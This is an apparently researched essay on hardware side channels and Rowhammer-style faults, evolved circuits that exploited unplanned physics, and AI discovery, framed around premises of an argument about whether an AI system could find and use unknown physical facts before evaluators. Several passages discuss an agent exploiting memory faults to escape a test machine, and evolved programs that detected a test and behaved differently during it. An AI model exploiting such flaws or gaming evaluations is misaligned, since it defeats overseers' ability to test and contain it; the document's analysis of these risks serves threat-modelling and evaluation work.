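Spectre and Meltdown, which several groups of researchers announced in January 2018, are also timing leaks. Both come from the way processors avoid waiting for data. Getting data from main memory can take about 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), long enough for a modern processor to carry out hundreds of instructions. In the meantime, the processor guesses what the program will need next and works ahead.

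Suppose a program may read a record only if the user has permission, and the processor has not finished checking. The last hundred checks passed, so the processor predicts that this one will too and reads the record. If the check fails, the processor discards the result. According to the processor's official description, the read then leaves no trace that the program can detect.

But the discarded work has moved data into the cache, a small memory inside the processor that takes only a few nanoseconds to read. A program can time its later reads to find out what the discarded work touched, and may be able to infer secret data from that. Meltdown exposed the operating system's protected memory to ordinary programs, mainly on Intel processors. Spectre also affected processors from AMD and designs from Arm, and was harder to fix.

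The researchers who discovered Meltdown believed it affected almost every Intel processor made since 1995, though they had tested it only on models from 2011 onwards. In 1995 other researchers had already warned that data could leak through the timing of a processor's cache. Processor designers knew that work the processor discarded still changed the cache, and cryptographers showed in the 2000s that cache timing could reveal keys. For years nobody combined these facts into an attack, until three teams independently discovered Meltdown in 2017.

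Hardware designed for AI can leak information in similar ways. Chips save energy by switching off idle parts, which take time to switch back on. NC State University (2025) announced in October that its researchers had used these delays to learn about AI models running on a processor. Some AI systems consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each question. The delays reveal which experts the system used, and can also reveal information about how developers trained it.

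### How reading one row changes another

Rowhammer changes data, so it is a fault rather than a side channel. A computer's main memory stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, made of a capacitor that holds the charge and a transistor that connects the capacitor to the rest of the chip. The cells are arranged in rows. To read anything in a row, the chip "opens" the row by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along it, which connects all the row's cells at once. The charge in each cell slowly leaks away, so the chip normally refreshes every row at least once every 64 milliseconds.

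Manufacturers have made memory cells smaller and put them closer together to fit more data on each chip. A smaller cell holds less charge, and its closer neighbours can disturb it more easily. When the voltage on one row's wire changes, some cells in the next row leak charge slightly faster. This does no harm if it happens once, but if a program makes the chip open the same row often enough, a nearby cell can lose so much charge before its next refresh that its bit changes.

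*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) was the first thorough study of the effect. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Intel Labs tested 129 memory modules (the small boards of chips that plug into a computer) from three manufacturers. They wrote a known pattern to each module, repeatedly opened and closed every row as fast as the chips allowed, and then checked every bit. They could open a row once every 55 nanoseconds, or more than a million times between refreshes.

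Repeatedly opening the same row of memory caused errors in 110 of the 129 DRAM modules tested, including every one from 2012 and 2013. *RowHammer* (2019) dates the earliest affected module to 2010. In the most sensitive module, errors began after only 139,000 openings, and in the worst case one cell in 1,700 was vulnerable.

The team also caused thousands of errors on ordinary Intel and AMD computers, using a program with no special privileges. A comparison program that read the same row many times without reopening it caused none, so the repeated opening was the cause. The team could not tell exactly how repeated opening made the neighbouring cells leak without examining the chips more closely. They suggested three possible mechanisms, and at least one major manufacturer confirmed that these were potential causes.

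### What the manufacturers' tests missed

Manufacturers had known that memory cells could disturb one another since the Intel 1103, the first commercial DRAM chip, released in 1970. They designed chips to reduce the problem and tested for it before sale. One published test, called "hammer", writes to each cell a thousand times and checks the cells nearby. A thousand writes is less than a hundredth of the 139,000 row openings that caused errors in 2014.

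A test that found every vulnerable cell in a module could have taken several days or more. Testing for the leakiest cells instead would not have worked. In one module, Kim and colleagues identified 984,000 cells that lost their charge unusually fast without being refreshed, but only 700 of them were among the cells that changed when the team repeatedly opened nearby rows.

Some computers use error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra bits to correct errors. The usual kind can correct one wrong bit in a group of 64 and detect two. In the same module, about 9.7 million groups had one error, roughly 182,000 had two, and more than 2,200 had three or four, which this kind of ECC might not detect.

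Some of the industry already knew about the effect. Intel filed patent applications about it in 2012, two years before Kim and colleagues published their study, but the industry had largely missed the security consequence. Reliability engineers look at how often a fault happens in normal use, and that rate can be close to zero. Ordinary programs rarely open the same row over 100,000 times in 64 milliseconds, partly because the cache handles most repeated reads. Security researchers study what happens when someone causes the fault deliberately. The team did this in three modules, testing each ten times, and more than 70% of the vulnerable cells failed every time.

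Kim and colleagues thought that attackers could use such errors to take control of a computer. Seaborn and Dullien (2015), who worked with Google's security team Project Zero, learned of the effect from the 2014 study and demonstrated such an attack.

Mutlu (2023) explains in *Retrospective* how his group found the flaw. They had built their test equipment to study how long memory cells hold their charge, and they knew that reading caused similar errors in flash memory, the kind in phones and USB sticks. So they checked whether this also happened in a computer's main memory. The first conference they submitted the paper to rejected it in 2013, and two of the six reviewers at the next one also wanted to reject it.

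### Defences that lasted until the next attack

The 2014 study also proposed a defence. Each time a row closes, the computer has a small probability *p* of refreshing one of the two neighbouring rows, each equally likely. The probability that a given neighbour is not refreshed when the row closes *N* times is (1 − *p*/2)<sup>*N*</sup>. If *p* is 0.001 and *N* is 100,000, this is about 2 × 10⁻²², low enough to ignore.

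But *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) explains that chips became more vulnerable as their cells shrank. Mutlu reports that some newer chips without protection fail after only about 10,000 openings. With the same *p*, the probability that a neighbour is not refreshed in time is about 0.7%, and an attacker could try many times a second. Raising *p* to 0.01 restores the original margin but requires ten times as many extra refreshes.

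Manufacturers used other defences, such as refreshing all rows more often or making the chip track busy rows and refresh their neighbours. Some claimed that their new DDR4 memory was free of Rowhammer. In 2020 Mutlu and other researchers disproved this by opening rows in a more complicated pattern. In a later study, researchers bypassed the built-in defences of every chip they tested. In 2023 two major manufacturers, Samsung and SK Hynix, published papers describing their own defences, nine years after the original study.

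Also in 2023, Mutlu's group described RowPress, a related effect caused by keeping a row open for unusually long rather than opening it many times. A defence that only counts how often a row opens can therefore miss it. Slashdot reported that the group used RowPress to cause errors on a computer that already had Rowhammer protection. Heat strengthens RowPress, whereas temperature made little difference to Rowhammer in the 2014 study.

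DDR5, the generation after DDR4, has stronger defences and built-in error correction. In September 2025 researchers from ETH Zürich and Google announced Phoenix, an attack that defeats both, according to The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025). They tested it on only one type of AMD processor and 15 memory modules, all from SK Hynix, according to Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*, so the result does not show that other manufacturers' DDR5 has the same weakness.

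Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, have their own memory. In July 2025, *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer errors on an Nvidia GPU. The attack changed only eight bits, but changing just one could reduce an AI model's accuracy from 80% to almost nothing. This is possible because a model stores its learned numbers in a form of scientific notation, and in a common 16-bit format, changing the wrong bit of the exponent can make a number 65,536 times as large.

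Nvidia recommended turning on error correction. In April 2026 researchers announced much stronger attacks that could take over the whole computer. One of them, GDDRHammer, caused on average 64 times as many errors as the earlier work, according to *GDDRHammer et GeForge* (2026). Reports differed on how much error correction helped. Sims wrote in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that it could only slow the attacks. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says that error correction stopped the earlier attacks the article describes.

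In August 2026 four researchers at the University of Toronto announced GPUThor, a Rowhammer attack that takes over a computer even with error correction turned on. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* lists four affected Nvidia workstation cards. The Next Web points out that Nvidia's advice was right for the attacks known at the time. The same was true of several earlier defences. Engineers had run mechanism tests on them, using known attacks, and a different pattern of memory use then defeated them.

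### How long the flaws stayed hidden

For each flaw, the table gives the dates of the first known vulnerable product and the first detailed public account. The product dates for timing and power are approximate because many companies introduced the technology gradually.

| Effect | First known vulnerable product | First open publication | Lag in years | Who knew earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio emission | Bell's cipher machine, by 1943 | 1985, van Eck (brief public mention in 1967) | about 42 | Bell and the US Army from 1943, the CIA and NSA from the early 1950s |
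| Timing | Commercial public-key encryption, early 1980s | 1996, Kocher | about 15 | Lampson described related signals in 1973 |
| Power use | Bank smart cards, mid-1980s | 1999, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun | about 15 | American engineers saw a similar effect in cipher machines by the mid-1950s |
| Spectre and Meltdown | Intel processors, 1995 | 2018, several teams | about 22 | Researchers warned about cache timing in 1995, and manufacturers learned of the attacks in 2017 |
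| Rowhammer in main memory | DDR3 modules, 2010 | 2014, Kim and colleagues | 4 | Intel by 2012 |
| Rowhammer in GPU memory | Nvidia RTX A6000, 2020 | 2025, Lin and colleagues | about 5 | No public record of anyone, though Rowhammer in main memory was well known |

Known physics explains all of these flaws. The radio emissions have the same well-understood cause as the pocket calculator's buzz on a nearby radio, and the other effects follow from the ordinary behaviour of transistors and stored charge. Most people who used the devices did not know they had these properties. The flaws are therefore strong evidence that unknown device properties exist and matter, but not that undiscovered forces do.

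The table also shows that a fact can be known to some people and unknown to others. For decades, American intelligence agencies knew how to read messages from the radio emissions of machines that most users thought were secure. This is a human version of the situation in the argument about AI, where one side uses a physical fact that the other doesn't know. But if NSA's suspicion about the Soviet limits was correct, the Soviet Union soon knew the fact too.

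### A television, a laptop and an undergraduate

Van Eck used a television, and researchers found Meltdown on ordinary computers. The GPUHammer team consisted of a professor, a doctoral student and a fourth-year undergraduate, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*.

If a small university team can find a serious flaw using one graphics card, a more capable AI system might find others using the computer it already has. It would not need to order materials or ask anyone to run an experiment, and it could test many ideas on the chip each second. This supports premise 2, that a system can learn an unknown fact from evidence it can get.

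The record gives less support to premise 3, that the system would learn the fact first. Evaluators and thousands of security researchers can also make discoveries that need only ordinary equipment. People have often made them independently at about the same time, as with Meltdown in 2017. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* reports that three teams working separately found GPU attacks in 2026. In such cases, an AI system that found the flaw first might have had a head start of only a few months, though it might have had a much longer one if it had combined the known facts about processors and caches in the 2000s.

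The risk also depends on what the system can do on the computer. A language model that only produces text has little control over which rows of memory its calculations open. An agent that can write and run programs has much more control, and Rowhammer, Spectre and Meltdown all work through programs. Evaluators can reduce the risk by running the agent's programs on a separate machine with no secrets and no network connection, where the agent would have much less to gain from a memory fault.

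The known flaws also provide little support for premise 4, that acting on the fact can cause harm nobody can undo. They let an attacker read secrets, change data or take control of a computer, and any lasting damage would depend on what that computer controls. Sims noted in April 2026 that nobody had reported a Rowhammer attack outside research.

### The flaws that are not in the table

The table includes only flaws that somebody found and published, so the flaws that are hardest to find are missing. We cannot use its lags to estimate how long a typical flaw stays hidden.

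Suppose each year's new chips contain two flaws, an easy one that people find after 3 years and a hard one that they find after 40. After 20 years, they will have found 17 of the 20 easy flaws and none of the 20 hard ones. A table of discoveries would show a lag of exactly 3 years, even though 23 flaws remained hidden. Real lags vary much more than this, but a record of discoveries is still biased toward short ones.

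Researchers can estimate the number of hidden flaws by comparing what separate teams find. If one team finds 10 flaws, another finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists, then the second team found 40% of the first team's flaws. If its 8 flaws are also 40% of all the flaws, the total is 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so 6 remain hidden.

By this method, the repeated independent discovery of Meltdown is reassuring only on the assumption that the teams chose where to look independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. The Meltdown teams had read many of the same papers on caches, so they were likely to look in the same places. No team would find a flaw whose discovery requires an idea nobody has had, so the estimate would not include it.

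The table is also misleading in the opposite direction, because it includes only famous and serious flaws. Most undocumented properties of a chip, such as the exact pattern of heat across its surface during a particular calculation, are probably useless to an attacker. A chip could therefore have an enormous number of unknown properties, few of them dangerous.

Manufacturers also keep creating new flaws. The oldest modules in the 2014 study showed no Rowhammer errors, because their cells were larger and farther apart. Even if researchers had found every flaw in the computers of 2008, they would have had to check those of 2012 for new ones.

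### Flaws found with the help of AI

Researchers have begun to use AI to look for hardware flaws. *μRL* (2025) applied reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error, to two generations of Intel processors. The program tried sequences of instructions on the real chips and learned from signs that data was leaking. It found new sequences that left readable traces of work the processor should have discarded.

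These leaks belong to the same broad family as Spectre and Meltdown. The researchers already knew what such leaks look like and designed the program to search for them. The study shows that automated search can find new examples of a known kind of flaw, which is useful to attackers and to manufacturers testing their chips. It doesn't show that the program could have discovered this family of flaws without that prior knowledge.

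Gurram, Idowu and colleagues (2026) used a language-model agent to run side-channel tests on encryption chips. These chips run many encryption steps at once, which creates electrical noise that makes the secret key harder to recover. The agent automates a type of analysis in use since the 1990s, so this work too improves the search for a known weakness.

The most capable general AI systems had less success finding flaws in hardware than in software, at least in public. Arteris' *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* says that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had been much more successful with operating systems and web browsers, and that neither had found a leak like Spectre or any other flaw in the chips themselves. Arteris sells chip-design technology, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and its claim does not cover later models. A company might also keep a serious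 flaw secret while the manufacturer fixes it.

One likely reason for the difference is that much software is public, while chip designs are usually trade secrets. An AI system can read a web browser's code and look for mistakes, but it rarely has the complete design of a memory chip. This secrecy is only a partial barrier, since Mutlu and his colleagues worked out almost everything about the hidden Rowhammer defences in DDR4 chips by testing them from outside.

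## Experiments in which automated search used effects its designers had left out

The AI searches for hardware flaws started from a known kind of weakness, but some older experiments gave the search no such hint. In these experiments, researchers let a program rewire a real electronic device more or less at random, measured how well each version did a task and kept the best ones. At least twice, the resulting circuits worked partly through physical effects that the researchers had not planned to use.

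The programs were evolutionary algorithms, which imitate breeding. Each candidate design is a string of bits. The algorithm scores every candidate in a group, copies the high scorers more often than the low ones and makes a few random changes to the copies. It also sometimes joins part of one string to part of another. Over many generations the scores usually rise, although the algorithm does not represent why a design works.

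### Telling two tones apart

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex presented the best-known of these experiments at a conference in 1996 and described it in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997). He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit a user can change by writing new settings into its memory. The experiment used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. Each cell can combine signals from its four neighbours and pass the result on. The settings for the corner took 1,800 bits, which allows about 10⁵⁴² combinations.

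The circuit had to tell apart two square waves (voltages that jump between high and low), one repeating 1,000 times a second and the other 10,000 times. It was supposed to output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock or with a capacitor and resistor outside the chip, but Thompson provided neither, and many people thought the task was impossible. A cell responds within about 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower wave lasts a millisecond, 200,000 times as long.

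For each trial, a desktop computer loaded a candidate onto the real chip and played it ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. The score depended on how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. About 5,000 generations of 50 candidates required roughly 250,000 physical trials. At five seconds each, they would take just over 14 days, and Thompson says the whole experiment took two to three weeks.

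The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one mostly copied the input to the output. At generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that Thompson says would look "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. By generation 3,500 the circuit seemed to work perfectly, but rare errors remained until around generation 4,100.

In earlier attempts, Thompson recorded only whether the output voltage was above or below a threshold, and the search failed. It needed a score that rose with each small improvement. This limits what such a search can find, because an effect that is useless until several parts are in place does not raise the score before then.

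### Cells that led nowhere

Digital designers treat every signal as a 0 or a 1 and follow rules that keep transistors fully on or fully off. Thompson did not impose those rules, so his circuits could also use the voltages in between and the exact timing of each change.

To find out which cells the final circuit needed, he first traced every path by which a signal could reach the output. Only about half the cells and wires were on such a path. He then fixed cells at a constant 0 or 1 and checked whether the circuit still worked. It needed just 32 cells, but a few of them had no connected path to the output.

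Fixing one of these cells in the top left corner caused stray pulses or a short delay. Fixing another, at the bottom right, badly damaged the circuit's performance, even though that cell's own output was not routed anywhere. Two signals that the circuit used passed through that cell on their way elsewhere. Thompson suggested that the cells affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current in one wire disturbs another.

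In later tests, neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy made from separate chips worked. The timing seemed to depend on a small electrical effect inside the FPGA, possibly charge slowly building up where the designers had not meant to store any. Thompson ruled out most other explanations but could not be sure of this one.

### A light bulb and an open window

During the experiment, the chip's temperature stayed within 5 degrees of about 31°C, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the faster tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. With the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, the chip's temperature fell to 23.5°C, and the slower tone caused similar errors.

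He also loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, the search had recovered perfect performance. The original best circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model.

The circuit worked across the range of conditions in its trials and became less reliable outside them. Thompson proposed to widen that range by testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, though he was not certain this would succeed. People often describe the circuit as more fragile than it was. For example, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) write in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory.

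### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search that Paul Layzell ran on a circuit board with ten transistors and electronic switches that could connect the transistors in any combination. He wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls steadily by itself. It had to run at 25,000 cycles a second without the usual capacitor. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so he also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the search started.

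Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating. When the researchers looked at the output on an oscilloscope, they saw a weak signal with a rapidly changing frequency. The circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which were steady enough over the 2-millisecond measurement to earn a good score.

The metal tracks on the circuit board served as the radio receiver's aerial. The transistors, the switches and the board itself had all become part of the circuit. Many of the circuits that did not oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close.

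Engineers had understood radio for about a century, so the search used an unknown property of the device rather than new physics. The effect was a side channel in reverse, bringing information in instead of leaking it out.

Some other circuits worked only while the researchers had an oscilloscope attached, because current flowed to ground through it. Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Reloading such a circuit restored it, whether or not the iron was on, but only if the program set the switches in their original order. Replacing the transistors with supposedly identical ones changed an oscillator's frequency by as much as 30%.

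Bird and Layzell argue that no practical simulation could have produced the radio, because whoever writes a simulation decides which effects it includes, and nobody would have thought to include radio waves from a computer across the room. They found only one earlier device that had similarly developed a new sense. In 1958 Gordon Pask, a British researcher, passed current through an iron solution, where threads of metal grew and dissolved. He trained the device to distinguish a tone of 50 cycles a second from one of 100 in about half a day, by increasing the current whenever it did what he wanted.

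### A quarter of a million trials

These results support premise 2 of the argument about AI, that a system can learn from evidence available to it to use a fact nobody knows. Thompson's algorithm had no concept of voltage or charge, but it produced a circuit that used an effect he could not fully explain afterwards. A system that understood electronics could presumably do at least as well with the same equipment.

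But the trials on the real device were essential. Thompson's circuit failed in simulation, and so did the oscillator, even when the simulation included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected. The useful details, such as the exact delay of each cell, varied between devices, and nobody had written them down. A superintelligence with complete knowledge of physics and the manufacturer's drawings would still have had to measure that particular chip or test designs on it. This supports the view that experiments cannot be skipped.

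These experiments give less support to the claim that experiments are slow and easy to notice. Thompson was working on another project while his computer ran the trials. Layzell's circuits each took less than a millisecond to load, 5 milliseconds to settle and 2 to measure, so in principle the equipment could have tested more than 100 a second. Adapting Thompson's tone circuit to a new corner of the chip took about 5,000 trials, or seven hours.

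Fragility also limits the harm such an effect could do. A system that discovered an effect on one chip might have to adapt it to every other chip it targeted, which would require access to each of them. Both searches could also rewire their hardware, whereas ordinary programs cannot rewire a processor. Some overlooked effects occur across many devices, though. Rowhammer, for example, appeared in most of the memory modules that researchers tested in 2014.

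### Errors in simulated physics

Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of surprising results from evolutionary algorithms, choosing them from 90 submissions. In many of these accounts, the search exploited a mistake in a simulator.

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to design the control program for a system that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the program adjusts the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good program had to stop the plane without putting too much force on it or its pilot. Almost at once, the search produced nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. The simulator could not store very large forces, so they rolled over to zero, as a car's mileage counter does after 999,999. The highest-scoring programs were applying an enormous force, which the simulator sometimes recorded as zero.

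Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved soft robots to move across simulated ground. To save computing time, their simulator updated a robot's position less often if its body had fewer cells. The search produced tiny robots whose lowest cells sank into the ground between updates. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, which gave the robots extra energy and made them vibrate quickly across the ground.

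Thompson's circuit is stronger evidence than the simulator errors because it shows that a real device can have usable properties that its designers did not account for. The robots' free energy existed only in the program, so a real robot with the same body would not have moved. Such cases show that a search will find gaps in rules that people wrote.

The distinction is less clear when the target is software. In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students' programs played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by making a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their record of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. This is a modest real version of Yudkowsky's imaginary noughts-and-crosses player, which wins by acting outside the game.

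One case in the collection is also a warning for evaluators. Charles Ofria was studying small programs that copied themselves and mutated. To remove any mutation that made copying faster, he tested each mutant separately and deleted the fast ones. The programs evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying during the test. When he varied the inputs, programs evolved that did the speed-increasing tasks only some of the time, so they sometimes passed by luck. This happened without any intention to deceive, because selection favoured programs that looked slow in the test.

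The collection cannot show how often any of this happens, because people submitted the cases they found most striking.

### Detector layouts from a search inside known physics

More recent searches have mostly looked for new designs within physics that people already understand. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in *Physical Review X* in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for better ways to detect gravitational waves, ripples in space from events such as colliding black holes. The American detector LIGO splits laser light between two arms 4 kilometres long. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms very slightly, and the change shows up when the light recombines.

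Ten mirrors and beam splitters (partly reflecting mirrors that divide a beam) can be arranged in more than 100 million layouts. Krenn and colleagues simulated a grid of beam splitters, each surrounded by four mirrors, and let their program adjust every part instead of testing the layouts one by one. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so the program can turn one layout into another by changing numbers gradually. A 3 × 3 grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers.

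The search used about 1.5 million hours of processor time. It found more than 50 layouts that did better in simulation than Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO, even after the team had tuned Voyager for the same task. Sensitivity improved by a factor of roughly 3 to 5 in the target frequency ranges.

This search also exploited omissions. The team scored each detector at 100 frequencies because, with fewer, the program produced detectors with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly the frequencies being checked. The team also found that its simplified designs had unacceptable thermal noise, caused by random motion in the mirror coatings. To reduce it, they raised the shortest allowed distance between parts from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and reran the optimisation.

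People could explain at least some of the results. Krenn and colleagues removed parts that made little difference and worked out how three designs functioned. One resembled a method that physicists had already proposed. Another used the pressure of light on 10-gram mirrors to amplify the signal about a thousandfold, which the team calls a new generalisation of a known technique. The third was the least intuitive, and they gave up half its sensitivity to make it simpler. Hanks, editor of the news site The Debrief, wrote that many of the tricks were still baffling, and quoted Krenn as saying that the task of humans is "to understand what the machine has done".

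All of these designs were unknown, but they follow from known laws. A physicist who does not understand a layout can still calculate its sensitivity with the same simulator, so checking a design here takes much less insight than finding it. Building one might be harder. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* says that some beam splitters would need a reflectivity accurate to about 0.1%, although others could be off by 10%.

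### Radio chips and the newest searches

Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*, used neural networks to design parts for very high-frequency radio chips. Engineers usually start from a familiar shape and adjust it, which can take years of expertise. The team instead started from the behaviour they wanted and produced designs, including complete circuits, in minutes.

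ZME Science worried that engineers who do not understand such a chip might miss flaws in it or struggle to trace a fault. The concern is reasonable, but the physics of radio waves in metal is well established, and engineers can simulate a finished part and measure it. Unlike Thompson's circuit, these designs also cannot depend on the quirks of one particular chip, because the search ran in a simulator that did not include them. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* reports that microwave parts designed by a similar method still perform well when manufacturing varies slightly, though this is a university's account of its own work.

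People still decide what the search may consider. *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026) notes that earlier methods of this kind handled only a single layer, divided into small squares that were either metal or empty. It proposes a method that can use several layers and finer shapes.

The same is true of recent detector searches. Klimesch (2026), in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, says AI methods have different biases from human experts and could therefore find measurement schemes that people miss. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose detector designs, but its simulator models the detector only in broad outline.

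*ADAPT for Science* (2026), which uses several cooperating AI agents, gives the exact formula for a detector's noise at each frequency *f*. With simpler letters, it is:

*H* = √(*N*² + (4 × 10⁻⁹ × *A*)² + (10⁻⁸ × *f* × *B*)²) / *S*

*N* is the quantum noise, *A* and *B* are the detector's responses to fluctuations in the laser's strength and frequency, and *S* is its response to a gravitational wave. A lower *H* means a more sensitive detector. The formula has no term for heat in the mirrors or vibration of the ground. A search that uses it might therefore choose designs that suffer badly from both, as the 2023 search did with heat. But unlike Layzell's search, which made use of radio waves, it could discover a helpful effect missing from the simulator only if someone let it test designs on real mirrors and lasers.

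## What AI systems have discovered so far, and whether people could check it

A search inside fixed rules can produce knowledge that people lack, even when people wrote the rules. In 2017 Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and became far stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that the best human players did not have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

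### Chess ideas that grandmasters had missed

AlphaZero combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible moves. When the network processes a position, each of its neurons takes a numerical value. Schut and colleagues defined a concept as a set of weights on those values. To find one, they took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and several that it rejected, then calculated weights that gave the preferred line a higher score than the rejected ones at every step. They kept most weights at zero so that each concept stayed simple.

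Many of the resulting concepts were old ideas or applied to only one position. The team therefore taught each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and kept it only if examples helped that version with new positions. They also required AlphaZero's games to account for the concept better than human games did. The two filters removed more than 98% of the concepts.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

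| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, scored the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn near the king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. With that pawn advanced, White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, because Black's king is exposed. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved. The grandmaster had missed this idea but called it clever after seeing the analysis.

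The study had no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept.

The new ideas are unknown consequences of rules that every player knows. AlphaZero needed only its own games as evidence, and a grandmaster could check its analysis on a board. That is encouraging for evaluators, but the team had selected concepts that were easy to teach to another program, so the study cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people would be unable to learn. Players had also studied AlphaZero's games for years without noticing everything in them.

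### Models that have read only old books

Some researchers have turned to past discoveries to find out whether an AI system can discover laws of nature. The Einstein test, proposed in 2025, would check whether a system given what people knew before a great discovery, such as the physics of 1904, can reach that discovery by itself. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has popularised the idea. According to the website Mentat, he said that current systems "clearly can't" do this.

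Ordinary language models can't take the test fairly because they have read about relativity. Researchers therefore train new models only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several of these models by how many bits they need to encode each byte of text, where fewer bits mean better prediction.

| Model | Parameters | Training text ends | Bits per byte, earlier text | Bits per byte, later text |
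|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 |

All three models do 30% to 41% worse on text written after their cut-off. This suggests that the developers kept most later writing out of the training data, although changes in style and vocabulary must explain part of the difference. An average over so much text would not show whether a few later pages about Einstein had leaked in.

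Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built GPT-1900 and gave it a version of the Einstein test. The website AI Productivity reports that he trained it on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from before 1900, then on about 2,600 physics texts by scientists such as Newton, Faraday and Maxwell. He then taught it to answer questions and described to it the experimental results that had led to quantum theory.

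Mentat reports that the model at one point concluded that light "must be composed of disconnected parts". This resembles Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in separate packets of energy. But the model then explained particles by comparing them to steam engines and rivers. In the Croatian article *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*, Berecki describes the attempt to reach relativity and quantum physics as unsuccessful.

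Even the promising answer may be less impressive than it looks. Newton had argued two centuries earlier that light consists of small particles, and his work was in the training data. Hla also chose which experiments to describe, knowing which ones mattered, whereas physicists in 1900 had to pick them out from everything else going on in their laboratories.

However, the failure is weak evidence about the most capable systems. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 700 times as many as GPT-1900 was trained on. There may not be enough surviving text from before 1900 to train a model of that kind, so the fairest version of the test may be possible only with weak models.

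According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy doubts that a language model could invent the assumptions behind general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He accepts that language models can find patterns in data and draw conclusions from assumptions, and he thinks one could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's starting assumptions. But AI models learn by reducing errors in their predictions, and the predictions of Newton's theory had almost no errors. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet. Zahavy thinks an AI system would also have proposed a planet.

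Einstein instead began by imagining that a person in free fall would not feel any weight. Zahavy takes this as evidence that such a discovery needs something like physical experience.

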